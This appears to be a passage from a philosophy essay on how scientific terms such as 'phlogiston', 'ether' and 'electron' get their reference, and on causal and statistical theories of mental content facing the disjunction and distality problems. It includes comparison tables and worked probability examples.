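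Psillos admits that choosing the core involves some reconstruction. He could add that the core depends on what the causal role really requires, and that Maxwell was wrong about what it requires. That is a good answer if the question is only what "ether" referred to, since a word can refer to something even if nobody at the time could have shown that it did. But it does not help a realist who wants to know which parts of present theories are true.

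A second objection is that the core description may not pick out a single thing. Rivat agrees with Steven French that the ether's mechanical nature was part of what made it what it was. Without it, the remaining description fits too many things, including a background space-time that contains collections of photons. The core must include enough to pick out one thing, but not so much that it no longer fits when the theory changes. Psillos replies that scientists usually take care to include about the right amount. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, doubts this, because the physicists who first experimented on electrons firmly believed that electrons always had an exact position and an exact momentum.

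### Priestley's gas, one use at a time

In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on the red calx of mercury and collected the gas that came off, which we now call oxygen. He reported that it was five or six times better than ordinary air for breathing and burning. He concluded that the gas contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it than ordinary air could, so he called it "dephlogisticated air".

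Philip Kitcher argued in 1993 that there is no single answer to whether Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred, because the referent of each token depends on the speaker's dominant intention on that occasion. When Priestley said that dephlogisticated air had made his breathing feel light and easy, he meant the gas he had just inhaled, so the token referred to oxygen and he was right about its effect. When he said that dephlogisticated air and "inflammable air" (hydrogen) could be exploded together to produce water, he meant the gas in his vessel, so he was again talking about oxygen.

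Suppose Priestley told a student that dephlogisticated air is what remains when all the phlogiston has been removed from ordinary air. He would have meant whatever fitted that description. Nothing fits it, because there is no phlogiston to remove, so this token of the term would have referred to nothing. On Kitcher's account, Fresnel's "light wave" similarly referred to electromagnetic waves when Fresnel meant light, whatever light might be, and to nothing when he meant vibrations of the ether's molecules.

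This explains how Lavoisier could learn from Priestley's reports while rejecting his theory. It also avoids saying either that Priestley discovered nothing or that he was right about phlogiston. Christina McLeish objected in 2005 that the account needs a principled way to sort the tokens, and that Kitcher does not supply one. Suppose Priestley said that dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning because it absorbs phlogiston so readily. He presumably meant both the gas in the jar and air without phlogiston, and saw no need to choose. McLeish argued in a second paper that philosophers settle such cases by judging which of a past scientist's statements ought to come out true, and that these judgements are unstable in the cases that matter.

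Hao answers part of this objection with a distinction from Keith Donnellan. Somebody at a party sees a man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The question is about that man even if his glass contains water. Suppose instead that the chairman of a teetotallers' union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's party, and asks the same question. If nobody is drinking one, he has not asked about anybody. Priestley was like the first speaker when he reported his experiments, because he had a particular gas in mind and referred to it even though his description was false. Hao accepts that other uses remain ambiguous. This doesn't refute Kitcher's account, since ordinary speech is often ambiguous too, but it means that the account is clearest about laboratory reports and least clear about statements of theory.

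Stanford makes the related complaint that Kitcher finds a referent for a token only when the speaker's intention did not depend on the false theory, so the fact that these tokens refer is no evidence that the theory was right. This is an objection to using Kitcher's account to defend realism, and it doesn't show that he is wrong about what Priestley referred to.

Stanford and Kitcher refined the causal theory in 2000, partly to deal with the qua problem, which is that a sample belongs to many kinds at once. They propose that a speaker who introduces a kind term relies on several samples, some contrasting things that are not of the kind ("foils"), and a set of properties. The term refers to whatever is inside the samples, but not the foils, that helps cause those properties. In Priestley's case, the samples could be portions of his gas, the property its power to keep a candle burning, and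 the foil "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), which puts a candle out. Ordinary air would be a bad foil because it contains oxygen. A procedure like this could not give "phlogiston" a referent unless someone had a sample. Chemists who thought they had one, such as those who identified phlogiston with inflammable air, had a substance that burning metals do not release.

### Newton's "mass"

McLeish's own suggestion was that terms such as "dephlogisticated air" partly refer and partly fail to refer. She was extending an idea from Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Field's example was Newton's word "mass". Relativity distinguishes a body's rest mass, m₀, which is the same however fast the body moves, from its relativistic mass,

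m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

which increases with its speed v. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that "mass" in Newtonian physics did not definitely refer to either quantity and partially referred to both.

A body with a rest mass of one kilogram moving at 0.6 times the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms, because √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8 and 1/0.8 is 1.25. In units of a kilogram times the speed of light, its momentum is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Multiplying the rest mass by the speed gives only 0.6, which is wrong. At the earth's orbital speed, the two masses of a one-kilogram body differ by about five millionths of a gram, so no measurement Newton could make would have led him to distinguish them.

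Field counts a sentence containing "mass" as true if it is true whichever of the two quantities the word stands for, and false if it is false either way. Otherwise the sentence is neither true nor false.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | By Field's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True | Neither |
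| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True | True |
| A stone at rest has no mass | False | False | False |

If we join the first two sentences with "and", the combined sentence is false on both readings, because each reading makes one of the two sentences false. So Newton's theory can be false as a whole even though neither of these central claims is false by itself.

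The obvious objection is that Newton meant rest mass. *Most Famous Equation* (2013) quotes his definition of mass in the *Principia* as a quantity of matter that depends on density and volume together, and a stone doesn't gain matter when somebody throws it. According to *The Newtonian Limit* (2013), the historian of physics Max Jammer similarly held that classical mass is inherent to a particle and does not depend on its motion, whereas relativistic mass does. However, Jammer also held that rest mass is just a special case of relativistic mass, and he described the classical and relativistic concepts as a standard example of incommensurable terms.

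Someone who prefers rest mass can even save the claim about momentum by taking "velocity" to mean the distance a body travels across the laboratory divided by the time that passes on a clock moving with the body. For the body above, this velocity is 0.75 times the speed of light, and multiplying it by rest mass gives the right momentum. But Newton believed that all good clocks agree, so he had no reason to mean one kind of velocity rather than the other, and the indeterminacy has only moved from "mass" to "velocity".

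Field's idea is harder to apply to Priestley. "Mass" has two candidate referents, and each plays much of the role Newton gave to mass. On McLeish's second reading of "dephlogisticated air", however, the term refers to nothing, so Priestley's report about breathing is not true on that reading. By Field's rule, even his best observations would be neither true nor false. McLeish's extension therefore needs a weaker standard than truth on every reading.

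### What the phlogiston theory got right

A theory may also owe its success to something other than the reference of its central terms. Stahl's followers treated combustion, the calcination of metals and respiration as one kind of process, and the recovery of a metal from its calx as the reverse. Chemists still group these processes together, as oxidation and reduction. In the early 1780s Priestley, who by then took inflammable air to be phlogiston, expected it to turn lead calx back into lead, and it did. Patterns like these support James Ladyman's view, in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, that phlogiston theory was partly right.

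Ladyman is a structural realist. John Worrall revived structural realism in 1989, using the example of light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he thought that the form of the theory survived from Fresnel to Maxwell but its account of what light is did not, and that we should commit ourselves only to a theory's mathematical or structural content. The phlogiston theory had no equations to preserve, so its structure has to be a pattern of relations between processes. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) offers a general theorem. If a later theory succeeds where an earlier one did, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the earlier success correspond to expressions in the later theory. Its examples are phlogiston and oxygen, and classical and relativistic mass.

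One could object that any theory built to fit a set of experiments will reproduce the pattern in them. Priestley's success with lead calx partly answers this, because he expected the result before he obtained it. But his success doesn't give "phlogiston" a referent, since a pattern in the old theory can correspond to a pattern in ours even if the old word named nothing. This is one reason for Ladyman's view that realists should not judge a theory by whether its terms refer.

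Hasok Chang argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. In *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, Hoefer and Martí report his suggestion that the word might have come to refer to chemical potential energy or to free electrons if chemists had kept it. The second suggestion has some basis, because electrons do roughly what phlogiston was supposed to do in metals. When a metal turns into a calx, its atoms give up electrons to oxygen, and loosely held electrons make metals shiny.

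Chang also holds that operational stability fixes a term's reference, meaning that people can repeat the procedures connected with the term and rely on the results. Hao objects that this standard is too easy to meet, since many procedures connected with phlogiston were repeatable. Chemists could repeatedly heat a calx with charcoal and get metal, for example. Chang might accept that "phlogiston" refers by this standard, because he wants to defend phlogiston. But what the term might have come to mean is a separate question from what it meant in 1770. Burning charcoal does not give off a substance made of electrons, and a chemist who said that phlogiston had entered the air was not describing the movement of electrons to oxygen. Geoffrey Blumenthal and Ladyman have also disputed Chang's version of the history.

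Cummiskey weakens the link between success and reference but keeps a test for reference. He takes from Richard Boyd the idea that scientists often introduce a term with a metaphor, as a prompt to find out how far the likeness extends. Physicists thought that the ether carried light somewhat as a liquid carries waves, although it could not literally be a liquid. On Cummiskey's view, such a term refers if something causes the phenomena and roughly resembles what the metaphor implies. This test is easier to meet than a full description, because the metaphor can be vague and wrong in detail. Nothing that carries light is enough like a liquid, so "ether" does not refer, and "phlogiston" fails in the same way.

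Cummiskey explains how empty terms can appear in successful theories by distinguishing predicting phenomena from "articulation", which is learning more about the nature of what causes them. He thinks that only articulation is evidence that a term refers. The caloric theory treated heat as something held in bodies like water in a sponge, and it worked well for melting, boiling and thermal expansion. But it never led to a better understanding of what caloric was, and it collapsed when experiments showed that heat and work can be turned into each other.

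"Roughly similar" is vague, and somebody impressed by Maxwell's equations might say that the field is similar enough to the ether. Cummiskey replies that unclear cases don't matter as long as the theory agrees with scientists about the clear ones. His distinction also has an advantage over Psillos's core, because scientists can sometimes notice, without waiting for the next theory, that they are predicting more and more while learning nothing about the thing itself.

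### Restricting a theory to what it has been tested on

Rivat designed his account to answer Stanford's objection about hindsight. He keeps Psillos's two conditions but restricts both to the range of circumstances in which the theory makes accurate predictions. A term cannot refer to something that would lie outside that range, and descriptions of anything outside it do not help fix the term's reference.

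His model is what physicists call an effective theory, which includes an estimate of its own limits. Galileo's law says that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate g. A physicist who suspects that the law fails at great heights can write the acceleration at height z as

g(1 + a₁z/z₀ + a₂(z/z₀)² + …),

where z₀ is some large distance and a₁, a₂ and so on are numbers for experiments to supply. When z is much smaller than z₀, the added terms make almost no difference, whatever causes them. Newton's theory implies that we can take z₀ to be the earth's radius, and a₁ is then −2. At a height of a hundred metres the correction is about three parts in a hundred thousand. Someone who knew nothing of Newton could still have had good reason to trust Galileo's law near the ground.

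Rivat concludes that "ether" referred to nothing. Maxwell and his followers thought the ether had a molecular structure that transmitted light mechanically, but their theories were not accurate at scales that small. They had good evidence that light behaved as a wave at larger scales, and "light wave" did refer. Similarly, chemists had evidence that something passed between a burning body and the air. They could have referred to it as a "principle of combustion" if they had left open whether the body released or absorbed it. "Phlogiston" failed to refer because they assumed the body released it and had no independent way to test several of their assumptions about it, such as that it was lighter than air.

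This is an improvement, since physicists could have applied the test before anybody gave up the ether, but it does not remove all of the hindsight. Rivat's test takes the core description as given and provides no way to choose it. If we started with Psillos's thin description of the ether, which includes only its carrying light and holding energy, it would be much less clear that the term failed. Rivat would say that this description fits too many things. The choice between him and Psillos therefore depends on how specific a description must be, as well as on what the theory had been tested on.

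Hao raises a different difficulty. Priestley referred to his gas, yet he explained its powers by its capacity to absorb phlogiston, and that explanation is not accurate in any range of circumstances. Hao therefore replaces Rivat's range with the conditions of the experiment. The description that fixes reference gives the causal properties that the thing appears to have and instructions for producing the conditions in which it appears to have them. Priestley's description is still exactly true of oxygen. His instructions were to heat the calx of mercury and collect the gas, and the properties were that the gas helped breathing and made a candle burn strongly.

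Early experiments on electrons pass the same test. Quantum mechanics says that the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum, multiplied together, are at least ħ/2, where ħ is a very small constant. A cloud chamber makes a charged particle's path visible as a trail of droplets. If a droplet located an electron moving at a tenth of the speed of light to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the minimum uncertainty in the electron's momentum would be about two millionths of its momentum. So electrons appear to have definite positions and momenta in a cloud chamber. This isn't true of electrons orbiting inside Bohr's atom, but physicists already had a referent for "electron". In 1897 J. J. Thomson had identified the particles in cathode rays by their negative charge and by a ratio of mass to charge about 1,400 times smaller than that of hydrogen.

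Hao argues that the instructions can fix the reference of "electron" without their description becoming part of the word's meaning. As with Putnam's "electricity", later speakers need not know the description. So on Hao's account, "electron" does not refer only to electrons in that kind of apparatus, or only to those in the northern hemisphere, even if all the first cloud chambers were there. That is why physicists could discover that the "beta particles" given off in radioactive decay were electrons, although the two terms came from different experiments.

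It is less clear that Hao has escaped the problem of choosing a core. The phlogiston theory also came with good instructions, so Hao has to use the list of causal properties to explain why its main term failed to refer. The list for "phlogiston" includes being given off in burning, but the list for "dephlogisticated air" omits the capacity to absorb phlogiston. Hao can defend the difference by pointing out that Priestley had a jar of the gas in front of him, while nobody had singled out phlogiston in that way. That is plausible, but it adds a condition that the instructions don't supply.

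### Reference as a practice that takes time

Carl Hoefer and Genoveva Martí think it is a mistake to tie reference to any core description. They imagine a slightly different history in which Thomson believed that electrons varied in mass and charge and were not parts of atoms. He would have been right about little more than their negative charge and their presence in cathode rays. The tubes of the time also contained negatively charged atoms and molecules, so his true beliefs would not have singled out electrons. Hoefer and Martí think he would still have been talking about electrons.

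Physicists introduced the neutrino because some energy and momentum seemed to be missing when atoms decayed, not as the cause of an observed effect. By the late 1950s they regarded having no mass as one of its central properties. When they learned in 1998 that neutrinos have mass, nobody concluded that neutrinos had never existed.

On this account, a term acquires its reference over a period in which scientists develop "epistemic handles" on a thing, such as instruments that detect it, ways of producing or blocking it, and further effects by which to recognise it. A description may start the process, but scientists can later discard the description. "Oxygen" may have had no definite referent at first, since Lavoisier believed he was naming the substance responsible for acids. By 1906 physicists had enough handles on electrons for "electron" to refer. Chemists seemed to have handles on phlogiston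 too, but these failed as they did more experiments, and they never developed a settled practice of using the word to refer to anything.

This account fits the history of science better than a single naming ceremony does. But chemists had used "phlogiston" for decades with agreed methods, and it is hard to say why their practice was not established, except that the word turned out to refer to nothing. Hoefer and Martí accept that successful reference depends partly on luck. They compare it to knowledge, which requires a belief to be true as well as justified, and nobody can tell that a belief is true just by examining their own mind. The comparison is fair, but a theory of reference should also explain what the lucky scientists were connected to. The qua problem returns here, because the theory must explain why their practice connected them to that thing and not to another that occurs with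 it.

### Verdicts on four terms

The table applies each amendment to the four terms. "Probably" marks a result that depends on how one applies the rule to the case. All the amendments imply that "phlogiston" referred to nothing and that Bohr's "electron" referred to electrons. Philosophers designed the amendments to give those results, so the results are weak evidence for any of them, and "ether" and "dephlogisticated air" are better tests.

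| Amendment | "Phlogiston" | "Dephlogisticated air" | "Ether" | Bohr's "electron" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core causal description | Nothing | Oxygen, if absorbing phlogiston is not in the core | The electromagnetic field | Electrons, if orbits are not in the core |
| Token by token | Nothing | Oxygen in some uses, nothing in others | Nothing | Probably electrons in most uses |
| Partial reference | Probably nothing | Partly oxygen and partly nothing, on McLeish's version | Probably partly the field and partly nothing | Probably electrons |
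| Metaphor | Nothing | Probably oxygen when Priestley meant his sample | Nothing | Probably electrons |
| Range of accurate prediction | Nothing | Unclear, because the theory behind the name is accurate nowhere | Nothing | Electrons |
| Experimental description | Nothing | Oxygen when Priestley meant the gas he had made | Probably nothing, if its mechanical nature helped to fix the term | Electrons |
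| Established practice | Nothing | Probably oxygen, once chemists could produce it reliably | Probably nothing | Electrons |

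## Misrepresentation and the causes that fix content

The amended theories of reference use Priestley's beliefs and intentions as part of the explanation of what his words referred to. Someone who hopes to naturalise content cannot explain concepts this way, because beliefs and intentions already have content. A causal theory of content has to identify the right causes without mentioning what the thinker means. Cases of error show how hard this is, such as when a walker at dusk takes a fox for a dog.

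### The simplest causal theory

On the simplest causal theory, a concept means whatever causes its tokens. Applied to the walker, the theory has an awkward result.

1. A concept is true of whatever causes its tokens.
2. Dogs cause tokens of the walker's concept, and so do foxes at dusk.
3. So the concept is true of dogs and of foxes at dusk.
4. The walker applied it to a fox at dusk, so the walker made no mistake.

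By the same reasoning, no use of a concept would be a mistake, because on this theory a concept's extension includes anything that triggers it. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, gives the example of a concept of snakes that is also triggered by lizards and, at dusk, by wooden sticks. On this theory, the concept would mean "snake or lizard or wooden stick". As Roche and Sober (2021) point out in *Disjunction and Distality*, it is acceptable for a theory to imply that a few beliefs can never be false, but not that no belief can ever be false.

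Jerry Fodor, who made this disjunction problem famous in 1984, saw that we cannot solve it by ruling out contents of the form "A or B", because some concepts are true of two kinds of thing. The concept of jade, for example, is true of both jadeite and nephrite. A theory must distinguish such a concept from one that is true of only one kind but that another kind sometimes triggers by mistake.

Replacing causes with correlations does not help by itself. Suppose dogs cause 90 of every 100 tokens of the walker's concept and foxes cause the other 10. Given a token, the probability that a dog is present is 0.9, but the probability that a dog or a fox is present is 1. The concept therefore correlates better with dog-or-fox than with dog. Fred Dretske's 1981 theory required a probability of 1, and here only dog-or-fox meets that requirement.

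### Four kinds of unwanted cause

Many things that look like dogs can trigger the concept of a dog, including foxes, wolves, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs. When they do, the thinker is mistaken.

Other causes act on the brain directly. If the vehicle of the concept is the firing of certain neurons, then LSD, a tumour or an electrode might make them fire when nothing in view looks like a dog.

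A question about an animal called Fido can bring dogs to mind, and Ryder (2009) suggests in *Problems of representation II* that thoughts of bones may do the same. Neither case involves a mistake, but the concept of a dog does not mean question or bone. So the disjunction problem is wider than the problem of error, because even a thinker who never made mistakes would have concepts caused by things they do not mean.

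Finally, a dog affects a thinker only through intermediate links, such as the light it reflects, the image on the retina and the activity of the optic nerve. Each link is a cause of the token, so a theory must solve the distality problem of explaining why the concept is of the dog and not of the retinal image. Ryder's analogy is a car's fuel gauge, which represents the amount of fuel in the tank and not the current in its wire, although the current moves the needle. A theory could exclude the causes of every mistake from what the concept represents and still have this problem, because the retinal image, unlike the fox, is present when the thinker is right.

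### Normal conditions

Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper used the photograph of Judy, proposed that content depends on the causes that operate in normal conditions. A tree usually adds one ring a year but may add none in a very bad year, so we can say that twelve rings mean twelve years if the weather was normal. Similarly, a concept might mean whatever triggers it when the light is good, the object is near and nothing blocks the view. The walker would not take a fox for a dog in those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who did might instead have a concept of the whole dog family, which includes foxes.

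Stampe's proposal also excludes most direct interference with the brain, since drugs and electrodes are not normal conditions. It may not exclude neurons that fire at random, since that could happen in any healthy brain. Nor does it exclude questions or retinal images, because hearing a question is normal and every normal sighting of a dog involves a retinal image.

Fodor had two more objections. First, if only dogs trigger the concept in good light, it could mean dog, but it could also mean dog-in-good-light, since the causes would be the same. Second, even if it means dog when the light is good, we need a reason to think it still means dog at dusk. Both dogs and foxes trigger it then, so perhaps at dusk it means dog-or-fox, in which case the walker was right.

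One reply to the second objection is that a concept has the same content on every occasion, so a single set of conditions must determine that content. But then we need a reason to choose good light over dusk, and Ryder explains why it is hard to find a reason that applies to all concepts. We need good light to recognise a tuba but darkness to recognise a star, so we have to know what a concept is of before we can say which conditions are normal for it.

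Jesse Prinz's condition instead selects whatever first caused the concept. A concept acquired from monarch butterflies is not a concept of viceroys, which look much the same, even if viceroys later trigger it. But by this rule, if a child acquired a concept from a fox at dusk, that concept could not be of dogs, however many dogs she met afterwards.

Artiga adds that the first monarch was also a butterfly and an insect, and that whenever a monarch causes a token, a butterfly does too. This is the qua problem again. Prinz's test is whether monarchs would still trigger the concept if they looked different. This may separate a concept of monarchs from a concept of monarch-looking things, but it cannot separate monarchs from butterflies, since both are natural kinds. Ryder thinks Prinz also still has to rule out the good light in which people usually acquire their concepts.

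### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, does not rely on good conditions or first causes. He observed that foxes trigger the concept of a dog only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a representation R means K if

1. it is a law that Ks cause tokens of R;
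2. if anything that is not a K also causes tokens of R, its doing so depends on Ks causing them, and not the other way round; and
3. this dependence holds at the time in question and is not just a matter of history.

To apply the theory to the walker, we imagine breaking one causal connection at a time. If dogs could no longer trigger the concept, foxes could not either, because they trigger it only when somebody mistakes them for dogs. But if all foxes turned bright blue, so that nobody confused them with dogs, dogs would still trigger it. The connection with foxes depends on the connection with dogs but not the reverse, so the concept means dog. It does not mean dog-or-fox, because the connection with dogs-or-foxes also depends on the connection with dogs, which would still trigger the concept if foxes did not. The question "What is a Sheltie?" also triggers the concept only because dogs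 do, so the concept does not refer to questions.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog salivates at a bell only because it already salivated at food. Without it, the dog's salivation would count as meaning food, although salivation is not a thought and cannot be wrong.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that electrodes do not fit the second condition. An electrode in the right place would make the neurons fire even if dogs could not. Fodor can reply that he offered only a sufficient condition for having content, so the theory does not apply to a concept that electrodes can trigger. But Ryder points out that electrodes or blows to the head may be able to trigger all our concepts, in which case the theory applies to none of them.

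Retinal images raise a different difficulty, because the result depends on how we break the connection between dogs and the concept. If we changed how dogs look, they would no longer trigger the concept, but the kind of retinal image they used to produce still would. So if dogs triggered the concept through only one kind of image, the theory would imply that the concept means that image. But many different sights and sounds of dogs can trigger the concept, and it would survive the loss of any one of them. In that case, there is no single connection that all the others depend on, so the theory gives the concept no content.

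Fodor replied that an unlimited number of patterns of stimulation can make a knowledgeable person think of a tuba, including a report in any language the person understands. He argued that no law can cover such an open-ended list, so the concept cannot mean the list. Ryder notes that this reply would not work for built-in perceptual representations, which do not depend on what the person knows. The reply is also incomplete for the concept of a tuba. It may show that the concept does not mean the list, but tubas still have to meet the second condition, and each familiar image of a tuba would still trigger the concept if tubas came to look different.

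Jadeite and nephrite look exactly alike, and a jeweller who lived before chemists could tell them apart might have used one concept for both. If jadeite could not trigger that concept, nephrite could not either, and vice versa, because the jeweller could not distinguish them. Neither mineral's connection with the concept is therefore more basic than the other's, so on this theory the concept means neither jadeite nor nephrite. It does not mean jade either, because its connection with jade depends on its connections with jadeite and nephrite, and they depend on it. The theory therefore gives no content to what looks like an ordinary concept of jade.

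Several critics suspect that Fodor's theory takes meaning for granted. The vehicle of the concept is a chemical event in the brain, and many things might be able to cause such an event independently of one another, so Fodor has to explain why foxes can cause it only because dogs can. He cannot give the natural answer, that the concept means dog and people mistake foxes for dogs, because he wants to explain meaning by dependence. He could say instead that foxes and dogs look alike, which explains why both trigger the concept without mentioning meaning. But dogs look like foxes as much as foxes look like dogs, so the resemblance does not explain why the dependence runs in only one direction.

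### Rupert's best test theory

Robert Rupert's 1999 theory applies only to simple concepts of natural kinds, and only if the thinker has not deliberately fixed what the concept is of. Such a concept is of a kind K if and only if Ks trigger it more efficiently than members of any other natural kind do. Efficiency is the proportion of the thinker's actual encounters with members of a kind that trigger the concept.

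The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a log of one thinker's encounters with three kinds of thing. Suppose the kinds are foxes, dogs and cats.

| Kind | Meetings | Meetings that triggered the concept | Efficiency | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 6 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| Dogs | 3 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Cats | 4 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |

Foxes are the most common cause of the concept, but dogs are the most efficient, so it is a concept of dogs. Five of the eight tokens were therefore mistakes. This is an advantage of the theory, because someone who lives among foxes and rarely sees a dog might well be wrong most of the time.

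The concept does not mean dog-or-fox, because dogs and foxes together triggered it in seven of nine meetings (78%), a lower rate than for dogs alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rupert could have used this argument but relied instead on dog-or-fox not being a natural kind. He needs the restriction to natural kinds anyway. Without it, the concept would for most people mean dogs seen close up in good light, because they trigger it more efficiently than dogs in general.

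Electrodes are not a natural kind, and most people never have one in their brains. LSD probably is a natural kind, but it affects the brain so widely that it is unlikely to trigger any one concept often. Questions are harder to exclude as the content of a concept. A child in a city might think of pigs whenever somebody asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but often fail to recognise a real pig. If questions count as a natural kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes, the child's concept of a pig would mean the question.

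Very good look-alikes are also a problem for Rupert's rule. Drone flies are harmless but look like honeybees, so predators leave them alone. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, suggest that as drone flies become more common, looking like a bee protects bees less, and bees might evolve to look less like typical bees. Drone flies would then trigger a predator's bee representation more efficiently than bees do. By Rupert's rule, that representation would represent drone flies, which makes it hard to understand why the predator refuses to eat the insects that trigger it. Rupert seems willing to accept this sort of result. He discusses females whose mate-choosing state responds best to males of another species, and suggests that the state might represent those males.

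### Usher's statistical theory

The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a similar theory without the restriction to natural kinds. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), he argued that a concept represents the things most likely to have caused it, not whatever did cause it, and that mutual information measures this likelihood. As Artiga and Sebastián state the theory, a representation Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every j other than i,

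P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ), and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

The first inequality, which extends Rupert's rule to things of every sort, compares different things that might trigger the same representation. The second inequality compares different representations of the same thing. Suppose dogs trigger one group of neurons and all mammals trigger another. Even if dogs trigger the second group more efficiently than other mammals do, that group does not represent dogs, because a dog is more likely to be present when the first group fires than when the second does.

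The mutual information between a representation R and a thing S is log[P(R | S)/P(R)]. If the meetings in the table were representative, P(R) would be 8/13, since eight of the thirteen triggered the concept. With base-2 logarithms, the mutual information is 0.70 for dogs, 0.12 for foxes and −1.30 for cats. The cat figure is negative because meeting a cat makes a token less likely. P(R) is the same in all three calculations, so mutual information always ranks the animals in the same order as efficiency does.

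Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats mistakes as a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain. His theory even allows most of an animal's danger signals to be false alarms. Suppose the signal occurs in all 5 of the animal's encounters with predators and in 95 of the 1,000 times that wind rustles the grass. Only 5% of the signals are correct, but the signal represents predators rather than wind because predators trigger it every time and wind triggers it less than a tenth of the time.

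On this theory, what a thinker can now identify fixes what her concepts are of. Usher accepts that Putnam's Oscars mean the same thing by "water", since each could identify either liquid equally well. He describes cells in monkeys' brains that responded to cats while the monkeys were sorting pictures of cats and dogs, and to long-legged animals after the task changed. He concludes that the cells came to represent long-legged animals. That conclusion is reasonable for the monkeys, which had learned a new task. But if the walker's eyesight fails and foxes come to trigger the concept of a dog more efficiently than dogs do, the theory implies that the concept is now of foxes, even though the walker seems only to have got worse at recognising dogs.

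The second inequality also implies that nobody can have two representations of the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of following a moving object by sight and by sound. If the visual representation is even slightly better evidence of the object's path, the auditory one does not represent the path at all.

Rupert had anticipated a similar problem about concepts of more than one kind. He allowed a concept to be of two kinds if both trigger it at roughly the same rate and nothing else triggers it nearly as often. This would let the jeweller have a concept of jade, which Fodor's theory did not. But if bees and drone flies trigger a predator's representation equally often, the representation would be of both, and the predator would never be wrong about a drone fly. This is the disjunction problem again, because we cannot tell from the rates alone whether a thinker has one concept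 of two kinds or regularly mistakes one kind for the other.

Usher's inequalities do not exclude electrodes or questions either. An electrode in the right place might trigger the concept of a dog nearly every time, more reliably than dogs do. He could exclude electrodes only by leaving them off the list of candidates, and the probabilities give him no reason to do that.

### Solving both problems at once

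Roche and Sober asked whether any theory that relies only on probabilities could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. Such a theory starts with only a list of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the representation. They tested seven basic theories of this kind and 240 combinations of them. The test was lenient, since a theory counted as solving a problem if it gave the right content for at least one assignment of probabilities, even an unrealistic one. Several theories solved one of the problems, but none solved both.

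Some of the theories start from the representation and ask what is most probable given that it has occurred. Let R be a token of the concept of a dog, D the presence of a dog and F the presence of a fox, and suppose that only one animal is present at a time. Then

P(D or F | R) = P(D | R) + P(F | R).

The probability of dog-or-fox given R is greater than P(D | R) whenever foxes cause any tokens of R, so on such a theory the concept means dog-or-fox. A theory of this kind can solve the distality problem as Roche and Sober define it, because dogs produce many different retinal images and a dog may be more probable than any one of them.

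Theories like Rupert's and Usher's ask instead what makes the representation most probable. They can solve the disjunction problem but not the distality problem. Let I be the presence of a suitable retinal image. Once we know whether I has occurred, knowing whether a dog is there makes no further difference to the probability of a token. It follows that

P(R | D) = P(I | D) × P(R | I) + P(not-I | D) × P(R | not-I).

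Suppose that 90% of dogs produce such an image, that the image triggers the concept 95% of the time, and that the concept occurs 1% of the time without the image. Then P(R | D) is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 86%, which is less than the image's 95%. With any figures, P(R | D) is an average of the probability with the image and the lower probability without it, so it is less than the probability with the image unless every dog produces the image.

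Combining the two approaches does not help. If a representation's content must be both its most probable cause and the cause that makes the representation most probable, dog fails the first requirement because dog-or-fox is more probable. If meeting either requirement is enough, the unwanted contents also qualify.

Roche and Sober found one formula that passes both tests, the square of P(D | R) minus the square of P(D). They admit that it looks strange and that nobody has explained why the probabilities should be squared. It also fails if we require that foxes, as well as dogs, make the concept more likely to occur, as they do for the walker. They do not think this discredits the whole approach, since other formulas remain to be tried. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes another information-based theory and claims that it solves the problems of misrepresentation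 and disjunction. The distality problem would still need its own solution, since several of the theories that Roche and Sober rejected also solve the disjunction problem.

Artiga and Sebastián's proof does not strictly apply to Rupert's theory, because his restriction to natural kinds is not a fact about probabilities. He can exclude retinal images by denying that they are a natural kind. Artiga and Sebastián reply that people do represent light and states of the brain. If these are natural kinds, the distality problem remains, and if they are not, the theory wrongly implies that nobody can represent them. This objection is not quite decisive, because Rupert could say that concepts of such things get their content in another way, but he would then have to explain how.

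Chris Eliasmith, who has defended a theory like Usher's, holds that a representation is never of something that a computation inside the thinker connects with it. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computation as the processing of representations, so we would need to know which states are representations before we could apply the rule. The rule also fails to exclude the light that reaches the eye, because that light is outside the thinker.

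The table shows which unwanted causes each theory excludes from the concept of a dog.

| Theory | Look-alikes | Drugs and electrodes | Questions | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Excluded, if we can say what is normal | Mostly excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Asymmetric dependence | Excluded, unless they are indistinguishable from dogs | Not excluded | Excluded | Not excluded, unless Fodor's point about laws is enough |
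| Best test | Excluded, unless they trigger the concept as efficiently as dogs | Mostly excluded | Some not excluded | Excluded only if they are not a natural kind |
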